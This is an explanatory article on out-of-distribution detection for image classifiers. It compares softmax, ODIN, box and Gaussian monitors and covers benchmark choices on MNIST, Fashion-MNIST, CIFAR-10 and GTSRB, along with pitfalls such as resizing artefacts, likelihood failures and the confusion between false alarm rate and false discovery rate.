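# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and the trade-off between detection rate and false alarm rate

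## The four datasets and the task of the detector

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained model in use receives an input unlike its training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it is of a kind that the network trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags images that seem to be OOD. Researchers test a detector on both kinds of image and usually report its detection rate, which is the share of OOD images it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of ID images it flags by mistake. Many of these tests use four small public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

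### Why a classifier always gives an answer

The last layer of a digit classifier outputs ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the classifier's answer is the digit with the largest number. Given a photograph of a shoe, it still picks the largest number and labels the shoe as, say, an 8. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, treat this as part of the definition of a classifier, which has to output one of its training classes and cannot answer "do not know". Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog that crosses the road in front of a vision network whose street-scene training data had no class for dogs, so any class the network outputs is wrong.

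A common approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate check for unfamiliar images. One could instead add an eleventh class, "something else", and train the classifier on examples of it, but this has two difficulties. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), Liang, Li and Srikant consider training on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and object that a network might have to be extremely large to both classify the former and detect the latter well. The training examples also can't cover everything that isn't a digit, so the next strange image may resemble none of them.

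### Score and threshold

For each image, the detector computes a numerical score from the image and the network's response to it. It then compares the score with a threshold chosen beforehand and either accepts the image or flags it. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software tool for building and comparing detectors, describes the usual rule: an image counts as OOD if its score falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold means more alarms. Some detectors instead measure an image's distance from the training data and flag the image if that distance is above the threshold. An accepted image keeps the classifier's label, while a flagged one gets a warning instead, which the surrounding system has to handle.

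A standard score is the highest softmax probability. Softmax is the function that turns the raw outputs of the last layer into positive numbers that add up to 1. For raw outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the softmax value of class $i$ is

$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j}}$$

If a network with three classes, T-shirt, trousers and pullover, is given a picture of a handbag, its raw outputs might be 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 (invented numbers). Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to roughly 152.8. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The network therefore assigns the handbag a "probability" of 0.97 of being a T-shirt, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts it.

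The 0.97 depends only on the gaps between the raw outputs. Subtracting 6 from each gives −1.0, −5.0 and −5.5, and softmax returns the same three probabilities because the common factor cancels. A network can therefore give the handbag low raw outputs for all three classes and still produce the 0.97 that a real T-shirt would get. It is safer to read the 0.97 as meaning that the image is very probably a T-shirt if it shows one of the three garments. The exponential in softmax also turns a difference of 4 between two raw outputs into a ratio of about 55 to 1 between their probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) argue in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential's fast growth is why networks seldom return an even spread of probabilities for an unfamiliar image.

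To measure the effect, they trained a small network on MNIST, fed it images that were not digits, and averaged the highest softmax probability. The average was 91% for random Gaussian noise, 92% for letters from printed typefaces, 86% for handwritten characters from a collection called Omniglot, and 87% for black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, ran a similar test in which a network trained only on digits gave about 4,000 of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images a probability between 0.95 and 1, so the invented handbag is plausible. Henzinger and colleagues plotted real outputs of a Fashion-MNIST network with three known classes as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for full confidence in one class. The points tended to lie at the corners or along the edges, even for images of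 a fourth class that the network had not been trained on.

Softmax can still be a useful score because a detector only needs familiar images to score *higher* than unfamiliar ones, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they mostly do. In their experiment, a random MNIST digit outscored a random Omniglot character about 96 times in 100, and a random typeface letter about 85 times in 100. The Omniglot characters' average score of 86% is a very poor measure of confidence, but the score still works for detection if the threshold is high enough. Henzinger and colleagues used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. Thresholds that high also flag some real digits, particularly the ones that the classifier gets wrong, which also averaged 86% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test.

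The range of the score also depends on the number of classes. With $n$ classes, the highest softmax probability cannot fall below $1/n$, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore easier to reach with two classes than with ten. To correct for this, Henzinger and colleagues rescaled their thresholds to the possible range, which turned 0.9 into 0.95 for two classes.

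Other scores start from the same raw outputs. ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, slightly alters the image and divides its raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 3 lowers the handbag's 0.97 to 0.67. Familiar images lose probability too, but they lose less if their raw outputs are further apart. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 3 and a threshold of 0.6 on their digit network, which filtered out much of the clothing and maintained performance on digits.

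### Two research communities

The work on softmax scores comes from machine-learning researchers, who speak of OOD detection. A second group works in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, and calls the detector a monitor. Azeem and colleagues explain that this group is interested in monitors because proofs about neural networks take a great deal of computation and are essentially infeasible for networks of practical size, while a check that runs alongside the network takes little. According to Cheng and colleagues, the two groups differ mainly in how they draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Formal-methods researchers enclose the values seen in training in a simple shape, so that all the training data count as ID by construction. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, for example, flags neuron outputs outside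 the ranges seen in training. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, also comes from formal methods, but its monitor fits bell curves to the neuron outputs. The two groups overlap much more in their datasets than in their vocabulary or test procedures.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Content | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Training images | Test images |
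|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothes, shoes, bags | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250, colour | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 |

**MNIST**, introduced by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues in 1998, is the oldest of the four datasets. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) still described it as the most widely used testbed in deep learning, and attributed this to its small size, which lets researchers test ideas quickly, and to the ready-made loading code in every machine-learning library. By then there was little room for improvement in accuracy, since published results had exceeded 99.7% as early as 2012 and 2013.

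Xiao and his co-authors at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, created **Fashion-MNIST** in response. They used front-view photographs of 70,000 Zalando products, 7,000 for each of ten classes: T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots. They shrank each picture until its longest edge measured 28 pixels, centred it, inverted the brightness and removed the colour. They left out white products because these hardly stood out from the pale background. The files have the same format as MNIST's, so researchers can switch datasets by changing the download address and, in OOD tests, feed clothing images to a digit network without resizing them. Clothing is harder to classify than digits. A support vector machine, a classifier that predates deep learning, reached 89.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 97.3% on MNIST with the same settings.

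**CIFAR-10** consists of small colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton selected from a much larger collection called 80 million tiny images. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, its purpose in 2009 was to evaluate generative models, and it became a classification benchmark later. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could count as either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class.

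CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images (1,000 per class), according to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's official download page. The benchmark table of Henzinger and colleagues, a standard point of comparison for later monitors, lists 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Probably someone entered the size of the whole dataset in the training column or copied the MNIST row. A 2024 library catalogue entry titled *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* has the same wrong figure. The error does not affect the results, because the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both calculated from test images, and the test count is correct.

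**GTSRB**, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains images cut from about ten hours of daytime video. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded the video from a car on German roads in March, October and November 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). Unlike the images in the other three datasets, these vary in size, and some of the signs are blurred, dark or partly hidden. Most networks need a fixed input size, so researchers rescale the images first.

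GTSRB's classes are very uneven in size. Its makers dropped any type of sign for which they had filmed fewer than nine physical examples, and otherwise kept roughly the frequencies found on the road. About a third of the images show speed limits. The average class has about 900 training images, compared with about 6,000 in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the rarest classes have far fewer. A false alarm rate over the whole test set therefore mostly reflects the common signs, and would barely change if a detector flagged every image of a rare sign.

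The images are not independent of each other either. Each time the car passed a sign, the camera recorded a sequence of frames, called a track. The makers kept tracks with at least 30 frames and took 30 evenly spaced frames from each. The sign grows as the car approaches, and the light and blur can change a lot over a track, but neighbouring frames look much alike. The published total of 51,840 images equals 1,728 tracks of 30. The 12,630 test images make exactly 421 tracks, and the 39,209 training images are one image short of 1,307 tracks, which suggests that a single frame is missing.

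Stallkamp and colleagues split the data by track, so that all images of one physical sign are in the same set, and said that the sets would not be independent otherwise. The official division into training and test images is therefore sound. But if a researcher sets aside a random part of the training images, for instance to choose a threshold, frames of the same sign end up in both parts. The held-out images are then close copies of ones that the network and detector have already processed, and the measured false alarm rate is too low. This is easy to avoid because the training archive described on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page already groups its images by track. Even with a clean split, the 12,630 test images show only 421 signs. In the competition that accompanied the dataset, one overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the winning program's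 errors.

### Why researchers use them, and how accurate the classifiers are

All four sets are free to download and small by current standards; the largest of the CIFAR-10 downloads is 175 megabytes. On a laptop, Henzinger and colleagues needed on average under three minutes to build a monitor from MNIST's training images and about 2 seconds to run it on the test images. Clustering the neuron outputs took nearly all of the building time. Azeem and colleagues consider MNIST and CIFAR-10 often sufficient for trying out a new monitoring method. Researchers in neighbouring fields also still test new methods on some of these sets. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) uses MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test a quantum-computing design.

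Classifying the images in these datasets stopped being difficult some time ago. The network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on CIFAR-10 in 2016 got about 95% of the test images right. On GTSRB, the winning committee of neural networks reached 99.46% in 2011, ahead of the best human volunteer at 99.22%. The best classifiers today should do at least as well.

The classifiers in detector experiments are often much less accurate than the best ones available. Henzinger and colleagues trained small networks on varying numbers of classes. Their test accuracy was 99% on MNIST, 91 to 99% on Fashion-MNIST, 88 to 97% on GTSRB and 71 to 95% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on the training images was 98 or 99% in every case. If a CIFAR-10 network gets 99% of its training images right but only 71% of new images of the same classes, it evidently responds to the new ones differently, so a detector that learned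 from the training images is likely to flag more of the new ones by mistake.

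## How the out-of-distribution test images are chosen

Researchers can measure a detector's false alarm rate on a dataset's own test images, but to measure its detection rate they must also supply images that are OOD for the network under test. They usually use images from classes left out of training, images from another dataset, or distorted copies of ID images. A detector can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, Azeem and colleagues found that one detector on an MNIST network ranked first on digits with added noise and joint last on digits with inverted brightness.

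### Held-out classes

The researcher picks $k$ of the dataset's $n$ classes as known and treats the other $n-k$ as novel. The network has $k$ outputs, and both it and the detector are trained only on images of known classes. At test time, images of known classes count as ID and images of novel classes as OOD. On MNIST with $k = 6$, for example, the network trains on the digits 0 to 5, and the test images of 6 to 9 are OOD.

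Machine-learning researchers often call this task open set recognition. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared collection of detectors and tests, splits both MNIST and CIFAR-10 into six known and four novel classes, and averages the results over five different choices of classes. Averaging matters because some choices are much harder than others. On Fashion-MNIST, ankle boots are probably harder to detect if sneakers are among the known classes. On GTSRB, holding out the 80 km/h sign but keeping the 30 and 50 km/h signs creates a novel class that differs from known ones by a single digit. A fixed rule, such as taking the first $k$ classes in the dataset's own order, tests only one choice for each $k$.

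*Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection* (Cottier, 2020) gives the main argument for testing on held-out classes from the same dataset. The dataset's classes are mutually exclusive by design, so an image of a held-out class has no correct label among the known ones. The images also come from the same source, so the detector has few differences in style to pick up.

The drawback of holding out classes is the extra training. Ahmed and Courville, in *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), hold out one class at a time, which takes ten networks for CIFAR-10 and would take a hundred for CIFAR-100. Cottier instead holds out a random half of the classes and repeats this ten times, regardless of the number of classes. In both cases, the tested networks are trained on fewer classes than a network meant for practical use would be.

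### Images from another dataset

When the OOD images come from a second dataset with different content, the network trains on all classes of the first. The easiest pair to set up is Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, resembles MNIST more closely than Fashion-MNIST does. For CIFAR-10, common choices are CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's. Any pair that includes GTSRB involves rescaling images.

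One trained network can be used for any number of such tests, so adding a test requires no retraining. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs as well as 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and 10,000 of uniform noise. Cottier considers noise unrealistic but useful for diagnosis, since a detector that catches one kind of noise and misses another has some systematic bias.

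### Distorted images

Azeem and colleagues divide OOD data into *generated* data, which they make by distorting ID images, and *collected* data, which they take from another dataset. Each group has several kinds:

| Group | Kind | Example for an MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Perturbation | a digit after a change of brightness or contrast, blurring, inversion or rotation |
| Generated | Noise | a digit with random speckles |
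| Generated | Wrong prediction | a digit altered on purpose to make the network misclassify it |
| Collected | Unseen object | a KMNIST character |
| Collected | Unseen environment | a house number from SVHN |
| Collected | New world | a CIFAR-10 photograph |

Generated images are easy to make in any quantity, and the researcher can set the strength of the distortion. Inverting an MNIST digit means replacing each brightness value $v$ with $255 - v$, which turns a white stroke on black into a black stroke on white. Adding noise means adding a random number to each pixel, and a wider spread of these numbers makes the distortion stronger.

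It is much less clear when a distorted image stops being ID. According to Azeem and colleagues, the distortion must be strong enough to turn an ID input into an OOD one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the label instead. A blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so it counts as "covariate-shifted ID". By that rule, most of the generated images in the table are ID, and so are the SVHN house numbers, which show the same ten digits as MNIST. If a detector for an MNIST network flags every SVHN image, its detection rate on those images is 100% if they count as OOD, but its false alarm rate is 100% if they count as ID.

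The label rule has its own problems. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and under enough noise a digit has no recognisable label at all. Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition, and it doesn't quite fit their rule. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there is a region $R$ of images and labels with

$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } \varepsilon > 0.$$

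Almost all out-of-distribution (OOD) data can lie where in-distribution (ID) data almost never occur. Inverted MNIST digits meet this condition because MNIST contains no black digits on white, even though all their labels appear in MNIST.

Cottier uses a definition that allows for degrees. It compares the training distribution $p_i$ with a much wider distribution of possible images $p_w$, which includes the training data:

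$$s(x) = \log p_w(x) - \log p_i(x)$$

An image is OOD if $s(x)$ exceeds a chosen cut-off $\gamma$. As the noise on a digit grows, $p_i$ falls and $s$ rises until the image crosses the cut-off. Nobody knows the two distributions exactly, so we can't use this rule to settle particular cases, but it shows that the boundary is a choice. The boundary also depends on the training set. GTSRB already contains blurred and dark signs, so a sign with a little extra blur may still be similar to the training images, while a clean MNIST digit given the same blur may not.

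### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD images resemble the training images in style and subject, while far-OOD images clearly differ from them. Yang and colleagues call a test set near-OOD if it differs from the training set only in what the images show, and far-OOD if its style is also obviously different. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD for CIFAR-10 because both consist of small photographs of objects from the same larger collection, while MNIST is far-OOD. Images from held-out classes are even closer to the training images than most near-OOD sets are.

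Grading OOD sets as near or far is partly a matter of judgement. Yang and colleagues count Fashion-MNIST as near-OOD for MNIST because the backgrounds are similar, but *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two datasets as "quite distinct". For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort OOD sets by subject. They sorted them by how well existing detectors did instead, so "near" there means only that a set is harder to detect.

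A far-OOD set is usually easier because the detector can use cues that have nothing to do with the content. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame and MNIST digits leave most of it black, so a program that counted black pixels would separate them almost perfectly. Researchers want to know whether a detector notices unfamiliar *objects*, and a good score on this pair wouldn't show that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that early tests used easy OOD sets, where a detector could do well by picking up superficial differences between datasets, and report that recent work focuses more on near-OOD.

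### OOD sets that contain familiar classes

Datasets borrowed as OOD test sets sometimes contain classes the network was trained on. Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, is a common OOD set for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its 10,000 test images, or about 12%, because they overlapped with CIFAR-10. On the uncleaned set, a perfect detector would have a measured detection rate of about 88%, and a detector could score higher only by wrongly flagging some images of CIFAR-10 classes. In Places365, a collection of scenes, 1,305 of roughly 36,500 images overlapped, or about 4%.

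STL-10 is a more extreme case. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) lists it as an OOD set but notes that it has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10, in larger pictures. Cottier also counted it as OOD for CIFAR-10 in a preliminary experiment. A detector that flags most of STL-10 is responding to the style of the pictures, because nearly all of the subjects also appear in CIFAR-10.

Researchers don't always agree on whether the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap. Cottier treats them as disjoint, while Azeem and colleagues warn users of this pair not to count overlapping classes as OOD. CIFAR-100 has a class of pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 leaves out, but a CIFAR-10 network that labels a pickup "truck" has not obviously made a mistake.

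Matching class names would not catch every overlap either. Azeem and colleagues show a GTSRB image, presumably of a sign with a truck on it, that a CIFAR-10 network might correctly label "truck", and they say it should not count as OOD. *CSI* (2020), a detection-method paper, dropped the ImageNet classes airliner, ambulance, schooner and parking meter from its OOD set for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has no parking meter class, but photographs of parking meters often include a car.

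### Resizing artefacts

The best-documented flaw is in photographs that researchers shrank to CIFAR-10's size of 32 × 32 pixels. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* took 10,000 test images from Tiny ImageNet and 10,000 from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as classrooms and bridges. It made two versions of each set at that size, one by cropping a random patch from each image and one by shrinking the whole image. Many later papers used these files.

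The method used to shrink an image matters a great deal at this size. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps single pixels at regular intervals and discards the rest, which leaves jagged edges and speckle, known as aliasing. Smoother methods such as bicubic interpolation blend neighbouring pixels. *CSI* reported that the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet images contained artificial noise from faulty resizing, and that a simple measure of image smoothness could detect it. The paper therefore introduced repaired versions of both sets.

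Ahmed and Courville had already found that shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images could be detected with hardly any analysis of the picture. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions, one for each colour channel, to the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and used the likelihood as the score. They measured average precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are OOD, summarised over all thresholds. Guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of OOD images in the test, which is 50% for two sets of 10,000. Their pixel model reached 99.77% on shrunken LSUN and 99.03% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet. When they held out classes of CIFAR-10 instead, it got 11.17%, compared with about 10% for guessing with one class in ten held out.

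Cottier repeated the experiment with a similar model and could reproduce the result for shrunken images only with nearest-neighbour resizing. He then tried other methods and averaged over a range of OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the average precision was:

| Resizing method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 76.6% |
| Box | 63.8% |
| Bicubic | 53.2% |
| Bilinear | 40.1% |

The photographs and the detector were the same in each row. Ahmed and Courville concluded that tests against other datasets were trivial. Cottier disagrees and blames the preprocessing of the widely used files. He proposes resizing the OOD images in the same way as the ID images, which for CIFAR-10 was probably bicubic. I think he is mostly right, but resizing can't explain everything. The pixel model also reached 96.84% on the Tiny ImageNet patches, which were cropped and not shrunk, although it reached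 only 58.06% on the LSUN patches.

Other papers confirm that the resizing method strongly affects results. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the original LSUN images in several ways and found that the results of some of the best detectors varied widely between versions. Nearest-neighbour resizing produced the images most similar to the widely used files, and it gave unusually low false positive rates. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also found severe aliasing with linear interpolation, and switched to a more elaborate method called Lanczos. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), one detector did no better than guessing on repaired LSUN images. Older results on shrunken LSUN or Tiny ImageNet therefore deserve little weight unless the paper describes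 the resizing.

### Why models trained on clothes give digits a higher likelihood

Training on Fashion-MNIST and testing on MNIST involves no resizing and no shared classes, yet it produced a surprising result for detectors that use a generative model. Such a model learns from the training images to estimate the probability density of any given image, called its likelihood. The obvious rule is to flag images with a low likelihood, and a model trained on clothes should give digits a very low one.

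Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the opposite. They trained a generative model called Glow on Fashion-MNIST and measured likelihood in bits per dimension:

$$b(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

$D$ is the number of pixel values, which is 784 for these images, and a lower $b$ means a higher likelihood. New images of clothes averaged 2.958 bits per pixel, and MNIST digits averaged 1.833. The gap of 1.125 bits per pixel is 882 bits per image, so a typical digit was about $2^{882}$ times as likely as a typical garment. The whole distribution of digits had shifted towards higher likelihood, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. The same happened with two other types of generative model.

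Ren and colleagues repeated the test with PixelCNN++ and reported the AUROC. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a random ID image has a higher likelihood than a random OOD image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They got 0.091, so a garment had a higher likelihood than a digit only about 9 times in 100.

They traced the failure to the background. PixelCNN++ predicts an image one pixel at a time, and the log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its pixels:

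$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

A black pixel surrounded by black pixels is easy to predict, so it lowers an image's likelihood very little. Digits are thin strokes on a black background, while a pullover fills much of the frame. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood, so the likelihood mostly measured how much of the image was black.

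To correct for this, Ren and colleagues trained a second model on the same clothes after replacing randomly chosen pixels with random values. The replacements destroy much of the shape of a garment, so the second model mainly learns the background. The new score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model. If both predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the shape of the object remains. The AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996. Over ten training runs, the averages were 0.089 before and 0.994 after. Detectors that used a classifier fell in between, with 0.734 for the highest softmax probability and 0.752 for ODIN.

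The correction needs settings, such as the share of pixels to replace, which Ren and colleagues chose using NotMNIST, a set of printed letters. Letters are much closer to digits than to clothes, so this tuning used some advance information about the OOD images. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the published result with the code provided.

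The original failure, on the other hand, is easy to reproduce. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.074 with a similar model. The same model got 0.361 with the handwritten characters of Omniglot in place of MNIST.

There are other explanations of the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues studied a similar failure, in which models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood, and concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Values from a different source, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, all lie near the peak, so the curve gives them a higher density than most of its own training data. For images, the approximation is

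$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

where $q$ is the OOD distribution, $p^*$ the training distribution, $\Sigma$ the covariance of each, and $H$ the curvature of the log-likelihood at their common mean. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so the difference is positive if the OOD images vary less. SVHN does vary less than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. The argument assumes equal means, and the exact calculation covers only a simplified version of Glow. It does fit two further observations, though: greying the images raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

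*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the failure more to the models than to the data. It shows that even a weighted sum of pixel values with a single cut-off can separate Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. The failure was worst in models with convolutional networks or with the building blocks that Glow uses, and milder in some more flexible models. Later evidence also suggests that the type of model matters. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023), a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, had an AUROC of 0.784 with a bound on the likelihood as its score. That is far better than 0.091 but still poor for telling clothes from digits. Ratio scores from the same model had AUROCs between 0.985 and 1.

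Flagging images with a *high* likelihood instead would raise the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.909, but this rule would fail if the datasets were swapped. Clothes have fewer black pixels than digits, so a model trained on digits should give them a lower likelihood, and flagging low likelihoods should work. Nalisnick and colleagues observed this reversal with the colour images, where a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood. Cottier's pixel model shows a similar asymmetry. Its average precision was at least 97.8% with SVHN as the ID set, whichever resizing method he used, compared with 40.1 to 76.6% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. A result for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is therefore incomplete without the name of the training set.

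### What a result on each kind of test can show

A high detection rate on held-out classes is good evidence that a detector responds to image content, because the known and novel images came from the same source and were processed the same way. It is weak evidence that the detector would catch images from a different camera or in a different style. The rate is also measured on a network trained without the held-out classes, and a network trained on all the classes may behave differently.

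A test against another dataset uses the full network, but a good result may come from differences in brightness, background or resizing. Running a pixel-level detector like Ahmed and Courville's on the same images is a useful control. If it also scores 99%, the test can't show that a more elaborate detector recognises unfamiliar objects. A detector also shouldn't flag every other dataset. QMNIST contains the same ten handwritten digits as MNIST, so a detector for an MNIST network ought to accept it. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) could not tell QMNIST from MNIST, but separated it easily from Fashion-MNIST.

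Distorted images can show how quickly alarms increase as image quality falls, which matters to an engineer worried about a dirty lens or a noisy sensor. They provide no evidence about unfamiliar objects. They are most informative when the researcher reports the classifier's accuracy at each strength of distortion. If the classifier still labels 99% of slightly blurred digits correctly, most alarms on those digits are a nuisance, even if the test counts them as correct detections.

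## What detection rate and false alarm rate count

After a researcher runs the detector on the ID and OOD test images, each image belongs to one of four groups. In the standard names for these groups, a flag is a "positive" result, as in a medical test.

| | Detector flags the image | Detector accepts the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Image is OOD** | true positive (TP), a detection | false negative (FN), a miss |
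| **Image is ID** | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

Five common rates are fractions of these counts:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{FP}{TP+FP}$$

The detection rate and the miss rate add up to 1 and depend only on the OOD images, while the false alarm rate depends only on the ID images. Precision and the false discovery rate also add up to 1, but they are fractions of all flagged images, so they depend on both the ID and the OOD images.

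The false alarm rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both have the number of false alarms as the numerator. A false alarm rate of 5% means that the detector flags 5 of every 100 familiar images, whereas a false discovery rate of 5% means that 5 of every 100 flagged images are familiar. Weather forecasters use similar names for the two. Their false alarm *rate* divides by the number of occasions without the event, while their false alarm *ratio* (FAR) divides by the number of warnings.

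To convert one into the other, we need the base rate $\pi$, which is the share of OOD images in the test. If $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{(1-\pi)F}{(1-\pi)F + \pi D}$$

If a researcher doubles the number of OOD images by adding more of the same kind, $D$ and $F$ should stay about the same, but the false discovery rate falls.

### How the number of known classes changes the false discovery rate

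In a test on held-out classes, the number of known classes determines the base rate. Fashion-MNIST has 1,000 test images per class, so a test with two known classes has 2,000 ID images and 8,000 OOD images, and a test with nine has 9,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images. To show the effect of the base rate alone, we can assume that a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% in every test. In a real experiment both rates would vary, since each number of known classes needs a newly trained network.

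| Known classes | False alarms | Detections | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 of 2,000 | 6,400 of 8,000 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 250 of 5,000 | 4,000 of 5,000 | 5.9% |
| 9 | 450 of 9,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 36% |

About one alarm in 65 is false with two known classes, and more than one in three with nine, although the detection rate and false alarm rate are the same in both cases. A monitor that flagged images at random would have false discovery rates of about 20%, 50% and 90% in the three tests, no matter how many images it flagged.

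The number of known classes also affects how accurately a test measures each rate. The tool by Azeem and colleagues can calculate a confidence interval for a measured rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ images:

$$\hat{p} \pm Z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $Z$ is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. A detection rate of 80% has a margin of 0.9 percentage points with two known classes, where 8,000 images are OOD, and 2.5 points with nine, where only 1,000 are. The margin on the 5% false alarm rate shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5 points. The formula assumes independent images, so the margins would be too small for GTSRB, where 30 frames show the same sign.

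### The "false alarm rate" of the Gaussian monitor

In their 2021 paper on the Gaussian monitor, Hashemi and colleagues define the detection rate in the usual way. They define the false alarm rate as the share of inputs wrongly marked as OOD "out of all marked inputs", which is the false discovery rate. But they also call it the Type-1 error, which is a different quantity. A Type-1 error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the image is ID, so the Type-1 error rate is the share of ID images that the monitor flags, which is the ordinary false alarm rate.

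The way Hashemi and colleagues chose thresholds doesn't show which of the two quantities they computed. In the Gaussian monitor, each neuron votes on whether an image is familiar, and the monitor flags images with too few "familiar" votes. They set the threshold at a quantile of the ID data. If the quantile is 50%, half of the known ID images pass, so the ordinary false alarm rate on those images is 50%. They then adjusted the quantile in each experiment until their "FAR" was similar to that of the box monitor. They could have matched either quantity this way, because raising the threshold gives more false alarms and they could stop at any target.

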